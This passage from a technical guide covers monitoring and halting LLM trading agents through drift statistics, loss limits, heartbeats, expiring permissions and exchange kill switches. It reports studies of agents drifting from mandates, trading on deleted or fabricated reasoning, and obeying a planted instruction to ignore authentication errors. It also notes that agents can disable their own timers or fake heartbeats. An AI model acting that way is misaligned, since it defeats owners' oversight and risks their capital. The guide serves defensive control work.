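| Results | Profit and loss, trading costs, fall from the account's peak |

A changed model identifier is visible immediately, and changes in behaviour can show within hours or days because every order adds evidence. A change in the link between signals and returns takes much longer to detect. Suppose an agent's accuracy in predicting the direction of the price falls from 55% to 50%. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 600 trades to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

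Even that estimate is optimistic, because trades opened on the same day depend on the same market. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analysed about six months of records from two groups of language-model agents, one trading real money and the other mostly using practice accounts. They found that uncertainty ranges were about 2.5 times too narrow when each trade was treated as independent. Correcting for this raises the number of trades needed for the coin-toss test to nearly 4,000.

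An agent's stated reasons are a poor substitute for monitoring its orders. Qu and Chen (2026) found in *CLQT*, a benchmark for agents that manage portfolios, that allocations often did not follow the agent's own analysis. The gap between analysis and allocation was similar in a year-long backtest and in four weeks of paper trading. A steady gap is a defect but not drift, so a monitor should check whether the gap widens.

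Behaviour can also stay the same while risk grows. In Barton and colleagues' group of mostly practice accounts, median leverage was 5 in both the least and most volatile sixths of positions, although volatility differed almost sixfold. The share of positions that ended in liquidation, a forced sale after heavy losses, rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. A monitor should track leverage multiplied by volatility, because leverage alone would not have shown this increase in risk.

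### Choosing the reference period

The reference period should include both quiet and turbulent days on which the agent ran with its current model, prompt and limits. Markets are usually busiest near the open and the close, so a monitor should compare the agent's activity at 9:35 with its activity at the same time on other days, not at noon the day before.

The owner also needs to know how much the agent's choices vary when nothing has changed. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that, with randomness set to zero, some models always gave identical answers to repeated financial tasks, while a 120-billion-parameter model did so only 12.5% of the time. Barton and colleagues had models choose a trade three times in each of 280 recorded situations. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90–95%. A different trade in the same situation is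 therefore normal for a Qwen agent, and the owner can detect drift only from the pattern across many trades.

### Comparing two periods

The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, compares a recent sample with the reference in three steps. Sort the reference values into bins, find the share of each sample that falls into each bin, and add up the differences:

PSI = Σ (recent share − reference share) × ln(recent share / reference share)

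Suppose an agent's reference orders were 50% small, 30% medium and 20% large, and its recent ones are 30%, 30% and 40%. The small orders add 0.10 to the population stability index (PSI) and the large ones add 0.14, for a total of 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates a stable distribution and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift.

That rule does not work well for an agent that trades little. With ten bins, 1,000 reference orders and 20 recent ones, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.46, so the alarm would fire on most days. With 500 recent orders, chance produces a PSI of only about 0.03.

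The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every order size, it takes the share of orders at or below that size in each sample, and then finds the largest gap between the two shares. With n recent and m reference orders, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about:

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

When the reference set has 1,000 orders, the limit is 0.31 for 20 recent orders and 0.11 for 200. A comparison using 200 recent orders would therefore detect the example's gap of 0.20, but one using 20 would not.

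Both methods suit scheduled comparisons better than constant monitoring. A daily test at the 5% level triggers by chance on one day in 20, or about 13 times a trading year, and more frequent checks produce more false alarms. Barton and colleagues saw one of their p-values (the probability of getting a result at least that extreme by chance) go from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data arrived. A halt set at 0.01 would have triggered on the first reading.

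### CUSUM on one-minute data

The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is built for continuous monitoring. It adds up small deviations that point the same way until they are too large to ignore. The two-sided version works as follows:

1. Standardise each new value: y = (value − reference average) / reference standard deviation.
2. Update the upward sum: U = max(0, U + y − k).
3. Update the downward sum: D = max(0, D − y − k).
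4. Raise an alarm when either sum exceeds the threshold h.

The allowance k makes the sums drift back to zero in normal conditions. Its usual value is half the shift one wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives an example in which the average rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh value. No single value leaves the usual band of three standard deviations, but the CUSUM passes 5 at the twelfth. The last point at which the sum was zero roughly marks when the change began, and therefore which orders to re-examine.

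The chapter's table for k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives a false alarm every 465 observations on average and detects a one-standard-deviation shift in 10.4. Siegmund's approximation, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses for its simplicity, extends this to other thresholds. For one side of the CUSUM, the average time to an alarm is:

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = shift − k and b = h + 1.166

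With no shift, Δ is −0.5. For h = 5, this gives 938 minutes on each side and 469 for both together, which is within 1% of the table's figure. For h = 8, it gives 9,556 minutes for both together. The next table uses the textbook's figures for h = 5, with one-minute data and a 390-minute trading day.

| Threshold h | False halt about every | Delay for a shift of 0.5 | Delay for a shift of 1 | Delay for a shift of 2 |
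|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 465 minutes (1.2 trading days) | 38 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 9,556 minutes (25 trading days) | 84 minutes | 16 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 10.3 | 95,400 minutes (1 trading year) | 131 minutes | 21 minutes | 7 minutes |

False halts become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises, while the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift grows only linearly. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes false halts about 20 times rarer and adds six minutes to the delay. A threshold of 5 would halt an agent that is working normally almost every day.

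These figures are in observations, so the time they represent depends on how often the agent decides. An agent that decides every 15 minutes produces 26 observations per trading day. At h = 5, it would have a false halt about every 18 trading days, and a one-standard-deviation shift in its behaviour would take over two and a half hours to detect. Monitoring more measures also makes false halts more frequent. Ten independent measures, each with h = 8, would together cause a false halt every two and a half days.

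### Why false halts are more common in practice

The table assumes independent, normally distributed data and an exactly known reference. Financial data meet none of these conditions, and small departures from them matter a great deal. The figures below are rough estimates from adjusting Siegmund's approximation for h = 8.

| Departure from the assumptions | False halt about every |
|---|---|
| None | 9,556 minutes |
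| The reference average comes from 20 observations and is off by one standard error | 1,000 minutes |
| Volatility is 20% above the reference | 970 minutes |
| Neighbouring minutes have a correlation of 0.3 | 300 minutes |

Autocorrelation, the tendency of each value to resemble the one before, makes chance deviations accumulate in the same direction. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022), which studies a related test on a fixed stretch of data, finds that autocorrelation multiplies the variance of the CUSUM statistic by about 1 + 2Σρ, where Σρ is the sum of the correlations at all time lags. If the correlation is 0.3 at the first lag and each later one is 0.3 times the previous one, the factor is about 1.9. Order size, turnover and volatility can easily be more strongly autocorrelated than that.

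Fat tails are extreme values that occur more often than a normal distribution predicts. A single value of 8.5 standard deviations is enough to move the statistic from zero past h = 8. Such a value essentially never occurs in normal data, but it occurs about once in 9,000 minutes in data that follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common stand-in for financial returns. Single extreme minutes alone would therefore roughly double the number of false halts.

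Skewed data can also make false alarms too rare. In the simulations in *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009), the interval between false alarms from a conventional CUSUM could be far longer than intended, as well as far shorter. A very long interval usually means that real changes also go unnoticed for longer.

An engineer can reduce false halts by modelling the autocorrelation and monitoring only the model's prediction errors, capping each standardised value at 3 or 4, or replacing values with their ranks, as *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) does. The most dependable remedy is to run the finished monitor over months of the agent's own healthy records and raise h until false halts are rare enough. This requires many more than 20 observations.

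### Moving references and constant checking

The Page–Hinkley test resembles a one-sided CUSUM but compares each value with the average of all values so far. It subtracts that average and a small allowance from each value, keeps a running sum of the results, and raises an alarm when the sum rises a set amount above its lowest point. It needs no separate reference period, which is convenient for a new agent, but drifting values also shift the average they are compared with.

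ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After each new value it tries the possible ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than:

√(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

Here n is the window's total length and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ = 0.002 and the window split in half, the share of purchases would have to change by 36 percentage points to trigger a cut in a window of 200 orders, and by 12 points in a window of 2,000. ADWIN suits a forecasting model that has to discard old data. In a halt, discarding it is dangerous, because the agent's new behaviour becomes the reference as soon as the window shrinks. The system therefore has to treat each cut as an alarm and keep the old reference until a person has reviewed the change.

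Conformal martingales address the problem of constant checking directly. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. Give each new observation a strangeness score, such as its distance from the average so far.
2. Calculate p, the share of observations so far that are at least as strange, breaking ties at random.
3. Multiply the stake by 1/(2√p). A very strange observation with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and an ordinary one with p = 0.8 cuts it to 56%.
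4. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches $100.

If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches $100 is at most 1%, no matter how often anyone checks. Three observations in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough to reach $100.

The guarantee holds only if the order of the observations carries no information, a condition that autocorrelation and bursts of volatility violate. The stake also shrinks in quiet times, typically to less than a hundredth of a cent after 50 uneventful observations, so a later change may take very long to detect. Resetting the stake to $1 whenever it falls below $1 fixes the delay, but then the guarantee is only that false alarms are on average at least 100 observations apart. With resets, the monitor is a kind of CUSUM and has the same trade-off between false halts and delay.

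### Drawdown halts

Raven-Agent's drawdown halt measures the account's fall from its peak as a percentage. *A Unified Approach for Drawdown (Drawup) of Time-Homogeneous Markov Processes* (2017) uses the plain difference instead and studies when it first exceeds a threshold. In that form, one can update the drawdown day by day, counting a profit as a negative loss:

drawdown today = max(0, drawdown yesterday + loss today)

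A halt that triggers when the account falls a fixed amount below its peak is a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0. A halt set as a percentage of the peak is the same test applied to the logarithm of the account's value. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) starts from the CUSUM and represents its alarm as the moment when a process has risen far enough above its running minimum.

Without an allowance, only the strategy's average profit pulls the sum back to zero. Sooner or later a run of bad luck will exceed any fixed threshold, however good the strategy. If the account follows a random walk with average gain μ and volatility σ, the average time until a drawdown of size a is:

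(e^x − x − 1) × σ² / (2μ²), where x = 2μa/σ²

| Average yearly return, with 10% volatility | Halt at a 10% drawdown fires after | Halt at a 20% drawdown fires after |
|---|---|---|
| +10% | 2.2 years | 24.8 years |
| 0% | 1.0 year | 4.0 years |
| −10% | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |

A 10% halt therefore stops an excellent strategy after about two years and a worthless one after one year. It limits how much the owner can lose, but its firing is only weak evidence that the agent is faulty. A 20% halt is better at distinguishing good strategies from worthless ones, but the owner loses twice as much before it fires.

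A CUSUM with a well-chosen allowance does not do much better when applied to results, because profits are so noisy. If the strategy in the first row loses its edge completely, a CUSUM on daily returns takes about 2.4 years to detect the change at a rate of one false halt every ten years. If the owner accepts one false halt a year, detection still takes about seven months. These delays are the main reason to monitor behaviour as well as profit.

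A drawdown halt also depends on how the software tracks the account's peak value. Withdrawing $5,000 from a $20,000 account looks like a 25% drawdown unless the software adjusts the peak. If the software leaves the peak unchanged after a halt, it will halt the agent again as soon as trading resumes. Resetting the peak avoids this but lets the agent lose the full limit again, so three successive 10% drawdowns would produce a total loss of about 27%.

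### Daily loss limits

A daily loss limit reacts to a bad day faster than a wide drawdown limit would, but it resets each morning, so it doesn't count losses from earlier days. An agent that loses 2% every day never reaches a 3% daily limit and is down 18% after ten days. A 10% drawdown halt would have stopped it on the sixth day.

A fixed daily loss limit also triggers far more often on a volatile account than on a less volatile one. An account with 1% daily volatility and negligible expected return will touch −3% at some point on about one day in 370. At 2% volatility, it will do so on more than one day in eight. The limit should therefore be a multiple of the account's normal volatility, with a fixed cap so that a volatile market cannot raise it indefinitely.

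The best evidence that automatic loss controls help comes from limits on single positions. Barton and colleagues recalculated the results of 6,400 closed positions, mostly in practice accounts, as if each had carried an order to sell after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. These orders would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoided liquidations. No exit rule they tried made the agents profitable, and loosening stops in the most volatile quarter of cases made results worse.

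In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 newly opened positions without their protective orders. Submitting each trade and its protective order as a single instruction would have prevented this.

### Studies of drift in trading agents

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models through 200 simulated trading days with a cautious, balanced or aggressive mandate. Some agents received a reminder of their mandate at every step. In a flat market, agents without reminders held 36% in cash and those with reminders held 49%, against an average target of 57%. In a crash, the difference in drawdown between the two groups was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the simulation as in the first.

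Safder and colleagues attribute this to mandates losing influence as market information accumulates in the model's context. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the headline figure suggests. They describe the agents without reminders as stateless, receiving only the mandate and the current market state, so it is unclear what accumulates. Maximum drawdown can also only stay the same or deepen, so the gap between groups can widen even if neither changes its behaviour. The study provides stronger evidence that reminders change behaviour, though not always for the better. In flat markets, they helped the cautious agent in 17 of 18 models and made the aggressive one worse in 16.

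*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents told to maximise profit would give in to repeated pressure to buy low-emission stocks instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stuck to its goal, apart from minor fluctuations. The newer models then took over an account, with its full history, from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

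In a related test, where the agent had to switch from cutting emissions back to making profits, several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings. The earlier *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift, which used the same kind of simulation, also found more drift through inaction than through wrong purchases. A monitor that checks only orders would miss this drift because failing to sell produces no order. To detect it, a monitor has to compare the whole portfolio with the mandate.

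*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an index of 12 behaviour measures that uses the first 20 interactions as a baseline. An alarm fires when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. The paper's results, such as a 42% fall in task success, come from simulated workflows, so they cannot show how often real agents drift.

Records from deployed agents are rarer and messier. Barton and colleagues found one agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that its user had deleted, and still cited that text three weeks later. Comparing the strategy the agent cited with the current version would have exposed this after the first trade. In their real-money group, the share of trades based on fabricated claims fell from 13.3% to 6.1% in three weeks. The model and the prompt template stayed the same, so behaviour can change without an update to either, though the market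 and the agents' memories also changed.

That deployment did not test a drift halt, because Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) calculated their behaviour measures afterwards and did not feed them back into trading (*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*). None of these studies measured how often a drift halt on a real-money agent fires correctly, falsely or too late. The delays and false-halt rates above come from statistical theory, so an owner has to check them against the agent's own records.

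### When drift is hard to interpret

An agent may set off alarms even when it handles a market change well. If volatility doubled and the agent halved the size of its orders, the alarms for input data and order size would both fire, although the amount at risk was unchanged. An agent that ignored the change would set off only the input data alarm, even though its risk had doubled. The monitor should therefore test order value multiplied by volatility, and a change in input data alone should not stop trading.

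A monitor can miss slow drift if its reference moves with the data. If orders grow by 1% a day and the monitor compares them with the previous 20 days, today's average is always about 11% above the reference. With a standard deviation of 30%, that is a shift of 0.36 standard deviations, which is below the CUSUM's allowance of 0.5, so the sum never builds up. After 100 days the orders are 2.7 times their original size. Against a fixed reference, a CUSUM with h = 8 on the daily average would fire on about day 34. A sensible design uses both a moving and a fixed reference, and lets only a person update the fixed one.

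When an agent is meant to change its own strategies, drift should be measured against a strategy version that a person has approved, not simply against last month's behaviour. Zhang's AllPath reviews its strategies every night, and for five weeks its revisions took effect without human approval if they passed mechanical checks. All 56 revisions passed, but the owner later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added, typically after eight days.

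A supplier's model update is different because the owner can often know about it immediately. The gateway should log the model's identifier with every order and stop accepting new positions if the identifier changes unexpectedly. The owner can then replay a few hundred recorded situations through both versions and compare how often the new model disagrees with the old one against how often the old one disagrees with itself across repeated runs. If the supplier may change a model without renaming it, a smaller daily replay can check for changes.

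A new prompt warrants the same treatment as a new model. In Barton and colleagues' pre-launch tests, moving one sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first raised the share of decisions that cited fees from 3% to 74%. Menon and colleagues' results suggest giving a replacement model a clean summary of the account instead of its predecessor's full history.

### From smaller orders to a full halt

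As with anomaly scores for single orders, most drift alarms are false if real faults are rare. With h = 8, an agent has about ten false alarms a year. If real drift occurs once a year, only about one alarm in 11 is correct, which hardly justifies stopping the agent. Suppose a second, unrelated measure also triggers in 80% of real cases and 2% of false ones. When both trigger, the probability of a real fault rises to about 80%. The measures must be unrelated for this to hold, and one volatile trading day can trigger several at once.

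| Evidence | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Input data have changed, but the amount at risk has not | Warn |
| One behaviour measure has fired | Halve the maximum order size and have a person look the same day |
| Two unrelated measures have fired | Reduce-only mode |
| The model has changed without notice | Reduce-only mode until the replay is complete |
| The account has reached its loss limit | Freeze, with protective orders left in place |
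| A person has confirmed a fault | Kill switch, then a decision on whether to flatten |

The response to a warning should generally depend on how certain it is that the agent is faulty, but the loss limit is an exception. It is based on how much the owner can afford to lose, so reaching it should stop the agent from opening new positions even if the agent is probably working properly.

Two published designs respond in steps. In Qu and Chen's, the system averages four scores between 0 and 1, for investment style, turnover, agreement with signals and adherence to the mandate. If the average falls below 0.7, the system warns the agent and halves the largest change the agent may make to any holding. Qu and Chen did not tune the 0.7 threshold against returns. An agent that scores 1 on the other three measures and 0 on adherence to its mandate still averages 0.75 and gets no warning, so each score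 needs its own minimum.

After a large drawdown, AllPath again requires human approval for the agent's changes to its own rules, and only a person can lift this requirement. This is a reasonable response to doubt about the agent's judgment, but it doesn't cap losses, because trading continues under the existing rules. This circuit breaker never tripped during the five weeks.

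## Halts triggered by time

A time-based halt fires when a period ends or an expected signal fails to arrive, whether or not anything looks wrong. It can therefore stop an agent even when the drift monitor has crashed or lost its connection to the agent. Many time-based halts stop the agent unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to trade, whereas a drift or loss halt lets it trade until there is evidence of a problem. However, a late signal will also stop an agent that is working properly.

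| Form | Fires when | New orders | Resting orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel-on-disconnect | The venue stops receiving messages | Usually possible after reconnecting | Cancelled, with exceptions |
| Countdown cancel | Nobody renews a timer at the venue | Depends on the venue | Cancelled |
| Order expiry | The order's own time limit passes | Accepted | Only that order lapses |
| Expiring permission | Nobody renews the agent's permission | Blocked | Stay, unless the gateway also cancels them |
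| Session cut-off | A set time of day arrives | Blocked | Cancelled or carried over |
| Blackout | An announcement is close | Blocked | The owner's choice |
| Limit on unattended running | No person has checked in for a set time | Blocked | The owner's choice |

None of these closes a position.

### When the connection breaks

The expected signal is usually a heartbeat, a regular message whose absence the receiver treats as a failure. Many exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect, which withdraws a customer's resting orders when the messages stop. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* sets out the steps:

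1. The customer chooses a heartbeat interval.
2. If CME receives nothing for longer than one interval, it sends a test request.
3. If it has still received nothing by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection.
4. It then tries to cancel the resting orders.

CME Group's *Session Layer* recommends an interval of 5 to 60 seconds, so orders can remain for ten seconds to two minutes after the last message.

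When a connection breaks, CME's automatic cancellation leaves good-till orders in place, although its kill switch cancels them. A clean logout does not trigger the automatic cancellation, so an agent that shuts down properly leaves its orders at the exchange. If the connection breaks during the part of the pre-open period when nobody can cancel orders, the automatic cancellation fails, and the customer has to try again later.

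Other exchanges vary the details. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* also allows two silent intervals, recommends setting each to five seconds if the connection is fast and reliable enough, and lets customers include good-till orders in the cancellation. *Cancel on Disconnect*, from the Canadian exchange group TMX, describes a version that also blocks new orders on the affected connection.

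The exchange monitors only the program connected to it, which for most retail customers belongs to the broker. FIA notes that brokers typically cannot tell the exchange that a customer has disconnected, so the customer has to ask the broker to cancel orders. An agent that calls a broker's tool every few minutes may not have a continuous connection at all. The only automatic time limit on its orders may be the market close, when day orders expire.

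### Countdowns at the venue

A countdown cancel cancels a client's orders unless the client keeps sending a specific request, so it works even if the connection stays open. Kraken's *Cancel All Orders After X* describes the crypto exchange's version. The client sends a number of seconds, which starts a timer in the exchange's trading engine. Each new request restarts the timer, and if it runs out, Kraken cancels every order in the account.

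Kraken recommends a 60-second timer, renewed every 15 to 30 seconds. Renewing every 15 seconds is much safer, because even if two renewals in a row are lost, the next is due 15 seconds before the timer runs out. With a 30-second interval, the next renewal after a single loss is due just as the timer runs out.

After the timer fires, it stays off until the client sets it again. An agent that reconnects and places new orders without resetting the timer has no protection. If the timer is on when the trading engine goes down, Kraken cancels all orders when the engine returns, so it advises customers to switch the timer off before planned maintenance. Setting the timer to zero seconds switches it off, and this requires only a key that can place orders. An agent with such a key can therefore disable its own timer, unless its requests pass through a gateway that blocks this one.

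Binance, another crypto exchange, has two versions. *Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (TRADE)* describes one that cancels the open orders in one symbol. *Set Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (Kill-Switch) Config (TRADE)* describes one for options that also rejects new orders until a heartbeat arrives or somebody turns the feature off. Only the options version stops an agent that has lost its supervisor but can still reach the market, because the other version lets the agent place its orders again after they are cancelled.

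### Permission that lapses

A firm can block an agent's orders at any venue by making the agent's permission to trade expire at the order gateway. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) describes a design for trading agents in which the user grants a mandate that covers instruments, order size, exposure, leverage, daily activity and an expiry date. A gate checks every order against the mandate, and good research results never extend the mandate.

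An agent's permissions can last for minutes or months. Hyperliquid, a crypto trading platform, lets a customer approve a separate wallet for an agent for up to 180 days, according to its *Exchange endpoint* documentation. That time limit ends forgotten permissions but does little to limit losses. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes five-minute permissions for AI agents, with a cap on renewals. With a cap of 12 renewals, the agent would have to stop after 65 minutes unless it obtained a new permission.

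Individual orders and approvals can also expire. Hyperliquid lets users set an optional time after which it rejects an order, so an order delayed by a network fault isn't executed after the price has moved. In AllPath, Zhang made approval links expire after 24 hours and work only once, even if the order then fails.

Short-lived permissions are particularly useful when one agent starts others, because stopping the first may leave the rest running. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes that every request from a sub-agent carry a recent heartbeat signed by the agent that started it. The receiving system checks the heartbeat's age on its own clock, so no stop message has to reach the sub-agents.

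Deochake tested this on five software-engineering agents by killing the program that directed them. With ordinary one-hour permissions, the agents made another 175 tool calls in 44.7 seconds, and their permissions still had most of an hour left. With the heartbeat requirement, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The rate was about four calls a second in both cases, so the difference came from how long the agents kept making calls. In a second test, a planted instruction told an agent to ignore authentication errors. The agent obeyed, but all ten of its attempts failed.

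### How much an agent can do before the timer runs out

Suppose a supervisor, a separate program that watches the agent, regularly renews the agent's permission at the gateway. Each renewal restarts a 15-second timer, and the gateway blocks all orders when it expires. If contact is lost just after the supervisor sends a renewal, the value of the orders the agent can still submit is at most:

exposure = orders per second × value per order × (timer + delay)

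The delay is the time the renewal takes to reach the gateway plus the time the gateway takes to react. With four $2,000 orders a second and half a second of delay, the bound is 4 × $2,000 × 15.5 = $124,000, or 62 orders.

This bound has to be calculated from the highest order rate the gateway accepts, not the agent's usual rate. An agent may normally send one order a minute, but if its execution program gets into a loop and the gateway accepts 100 orders a second, the same timer allows $3.1 million. The message limit and the order-value limit are therefore part of the time-based halt. The bound leaves out positions the agent already holds and resting orders, which can still fill.

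A permission can also expire after a set number of operations, which limits how many an agent can complete after the permission is revoked, however fast it works. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares this kind of limit with a time limit. In a simulation, an agent performed 100 operations per time step. After its permission was revoked, it completed 6,000 operations when the limit was 60 steps and 50 when the limit was 50 operations.

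In the trading example, the supervisor could renew every five seconds and allow 30 orders each time, of which the agent normally uses 20. After losing contact, the agent could submit at most $60,000 of orders, even if it were stuck in a loop. But at its normal pace it would run out of orders after 7.5 seconds, so a single lost renewal would stop it until the next one arrived. Using both an order count and a timer makes sense, because the count limits a fast agent and the timer stops a slow one from trading for hours on an old permission.

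### Who should send the heartbeat

A heartbeat shows only that the software sending it is running. An agent caught in a loop may keep sending heartbeats while it buys the same stock over and over. Cancel-on-disconnect cannot stop this, because CME treats any message, including the unwanted orders, as evidence that the connection is active. If separate software maintains the connection, the heartbeats can also continue after the agent has crashed.

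*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting what AI agents are doing, suggests sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop, so that they stop if the loop freezes. A monitoring server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a signal, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay. Each heartbeat should also carry a counter that rises with every completed step, such as a model call. If the counter stops rising for too long while the agent has work in progress, the server marks it as stalled, unless the agent is waiting for a person's approval.

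The counter detects an agent that is stuck, but not one that keeps completing the wrong steps, such as placing the same order repeatedly. Gosmar and colleagues also acknowledge that a compromised agent can send correct-looking heartbeats indefinitely, so their design accepts reports from other components.

The agent's heartbeat should therefore go to the supervisor, and only the supervisor should be able to renew the permission. It needs its own credential and preferably its own machine. Otherwise the agent could approve itself, as it can with tastytrade's confirmation token. Before each renewal, the supervisor should check that:

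- the agent's heartbeat is recent and its market data are current
- its record of orders and positions matches the broker's
- its recent orders are not repeats of one another
- the software that carries out stop-losses can do so

The last check would have mattered at Hygentra, whose engine could not carry out stop-losses for 13 days in August. Naja and colleagues report that reconciliation jobs and corrections from the venue's records, rather than the normal exits, closed 30 positions in that time. The engine was probably still running, so a heartbeat that showed only that it was running would have continued. A supervisor that regularly tested a stop-loss on a practice position would have withheld its renewal on the first day.

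As with drift measures, every extra check adds false halts. Checks that depend on slow systems, such as matching positions with the broker, should run less often. The supervisor can use the latest result if it is recent enough.

The heartbeat also has to match the agent's pace. Wang and Saxena report a median of over four minutes per TradingAgents decision, so a 60-second timer that reset only after a completed decision would stop the agent in almost every round. Resetting the timer after each model call avoids this.

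### Clocks that disagree

An expiry time is unreliable if the sender's and receiver's clocks differ. In Deochake's main setting, a parent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the receiver accepts one up to 30 seconds old, so access ends within 40 seconds. If the receiver's clock runs 30 seconds slow, heartbeats appear newer than they are and the window grows to 70 seconds, which lets a faulty agent continue for longer. If the clock runs more than 30 seconds fast, the receiver rejects every heartbeat and stops even a sound agent.

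Hyperliquid's scheduled cancellation takes a clock time at least five seconds in the future. If the client's clock is 20 seconds ahead, a countdown meant to last 30 seconds will last 50. Kraken avoids this because the client sends a duration and the exchange times it.

A duration has a problem too, because a renewal stuck in a queue for 40 seconds still starts a full new period when it arrives. The half-second delay assumed in the exposure bound is then too short. The gateway can solve both problems by sending the supervisor a random number to sign and return. It then counts the 15 seconds on its own clock from the moment it sent the number, so a late reply doesn't give the agent extra time.

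### False cancellations and lost hedges

A brief network fault looks the same to an exchange as a crashed agent. Suppose the connection drops for 12 seconds and the exchange cancels the agent's orders after 10. The agent loses sound orders and their place in the queue, since exchanges commonly fill orders at the same price in order of arrival. If the price touches the agent's limit after the cancellation but before the connection returns, the agent misses the trade.

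Allowing for a few lost heartbeats prevents many of these cancellations. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents with one heartbeat in ten lost at random. When the receiver accepted heartbeats up to 10 seconds old, it wrongly denied 1.11% of requests. With a 30-second limit, it wrongly denied 0.15%. The long-run rate at 30 seconds should be lower, because four random losses in a row happen 0.01% of the time. Most of the denials probably came at the start, when a sub-agent whose first heartbeat was lost had no older one to use. Real faults are harder to tolerate than random losses. A 45-second outage loses every heartbeat, so sending them more often would not help.

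A correct cancellation can also increase risk. Suppose an agent has bought $50,000 of bitcoin at one venue and has a resting order at another to sell $50,000 of bitcoin futures as a hedge. The second venue loses contact with the agent and cancels the order. The agent still owns the bitcoin, and a 3% fall costs it $1,500 that the hedge could have offset. FIA therefore wants cancel-on-disconnect to be optional, but notes that it may be the only mechanical way to remove orders after a major network failure at the customer.

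These halts can also cancel protective orders. *Cancel all after* on Orderly Network, another crypto trading platform, covers both ordinary and "algo" orders, so it would presumably cancel a stop-loss placed as an algo order. At CME, a customer can enter a protective order as a good-till order, which stays active if the connection is lost. Where a venue has no such exception, a separate program with its own connection should be ready to restore the protection.

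### Cut-offs, blackouts and markets that never close

A session cut-off limits what an agent can do near the close or overnight, when its owner is less likely to be watching and the price can jump before the next open. A stock-trading agent might switch to reduce-only mode at 3:30 p.m., cancel its remaining orders at 3:55 and stay blocked until a person starts it the next morning.

The cut-off has to come before the exchange's own deadline for cancelling orders. In one schedule in Cboe's *Cancellation of Carried Orders or Quotes Between Sessions*, new orders stop at 10:30 a.m. and customers then have five minutes to cancel. Cboe carries good-till orders over to the next part of the session. A cut-off set for 10:40 would miss the cancellation window.

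A blackout stops an agent from trading around a scheduled announcement, for instance from 8:25 to 8:45 a.m. in New York when the US jobs report comes out at 8:30. It should normally cancel resting orders first, because faster traders will fill them at the old price as soon as the news is out. Reduce-only mode, which lets the agent shrink positions but not add to them, is usually better than a full block because the agent may need to exit a position. A blackout does not protect against unscheduled news, including fake headlines.

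A blackout can silently fall at the wrong time when countries change their clocks on different dates. A firm in London may store the 8:30 a.m. US release as 1:30 p.m., which is right for most of the year. But for two or three weeks in March, after US clocks change and before British ones do, the report comes out at 12:30 p.m. London time, an hour before the blackout begins.

Crypto markets never close, so the trading day has no natural end at which to check on the agent, and the owner has to set a review time. A 24-hour limit on unattended running puts the agent into reduce-only mode unless a person has reviewed its positions and recent trades in the past day. The agent shouldn't sell everything when the limit expires, since the owner may just have overslept. The deadline should fall in the owner's waking hours, with a warning some hours before.

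A longer limit is useful for the strategy itself. In Barton and colleagues' records, one agent was still citing strategy text three weeks after its user had deleted it. If the agent's permission had been tied to that text and renewed weekly, it could have continued for a week at most.

### Choosing the timer

The exposure that the owner can accept gives the longest possible timer:

longest timer = accepted exposure / (orders per second × value per order) − delay

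For the agent with four $2,000 orders a second, a limit of $50,000 allows a timeout of 5.75 seconds. If the connection often drops for longer than that, reducing the agent's maximum order rate is better than accepting frequent false halts. At one order a second, the same limit allows 24.5 seconds.

Within that maximum, the choice depends on the cost of false cancellations. Suppose the firm's connection log for the past year shows 200 interruptions longer than 5 seconds, 40 longer than 15 seconds, and 10 longer than 60 seconds. Each false cancellation costs $30 in missed trades. Once a year, the supervisor loses contact while the agent is malfunctioning, and the firm loses 2% of the value of the orders submitted before the block.

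| Timer | Exposure | Yearly loss from the real fault | Yearly cost of false cancellations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $44,000 | $880 | $6,000 | $6,880 |
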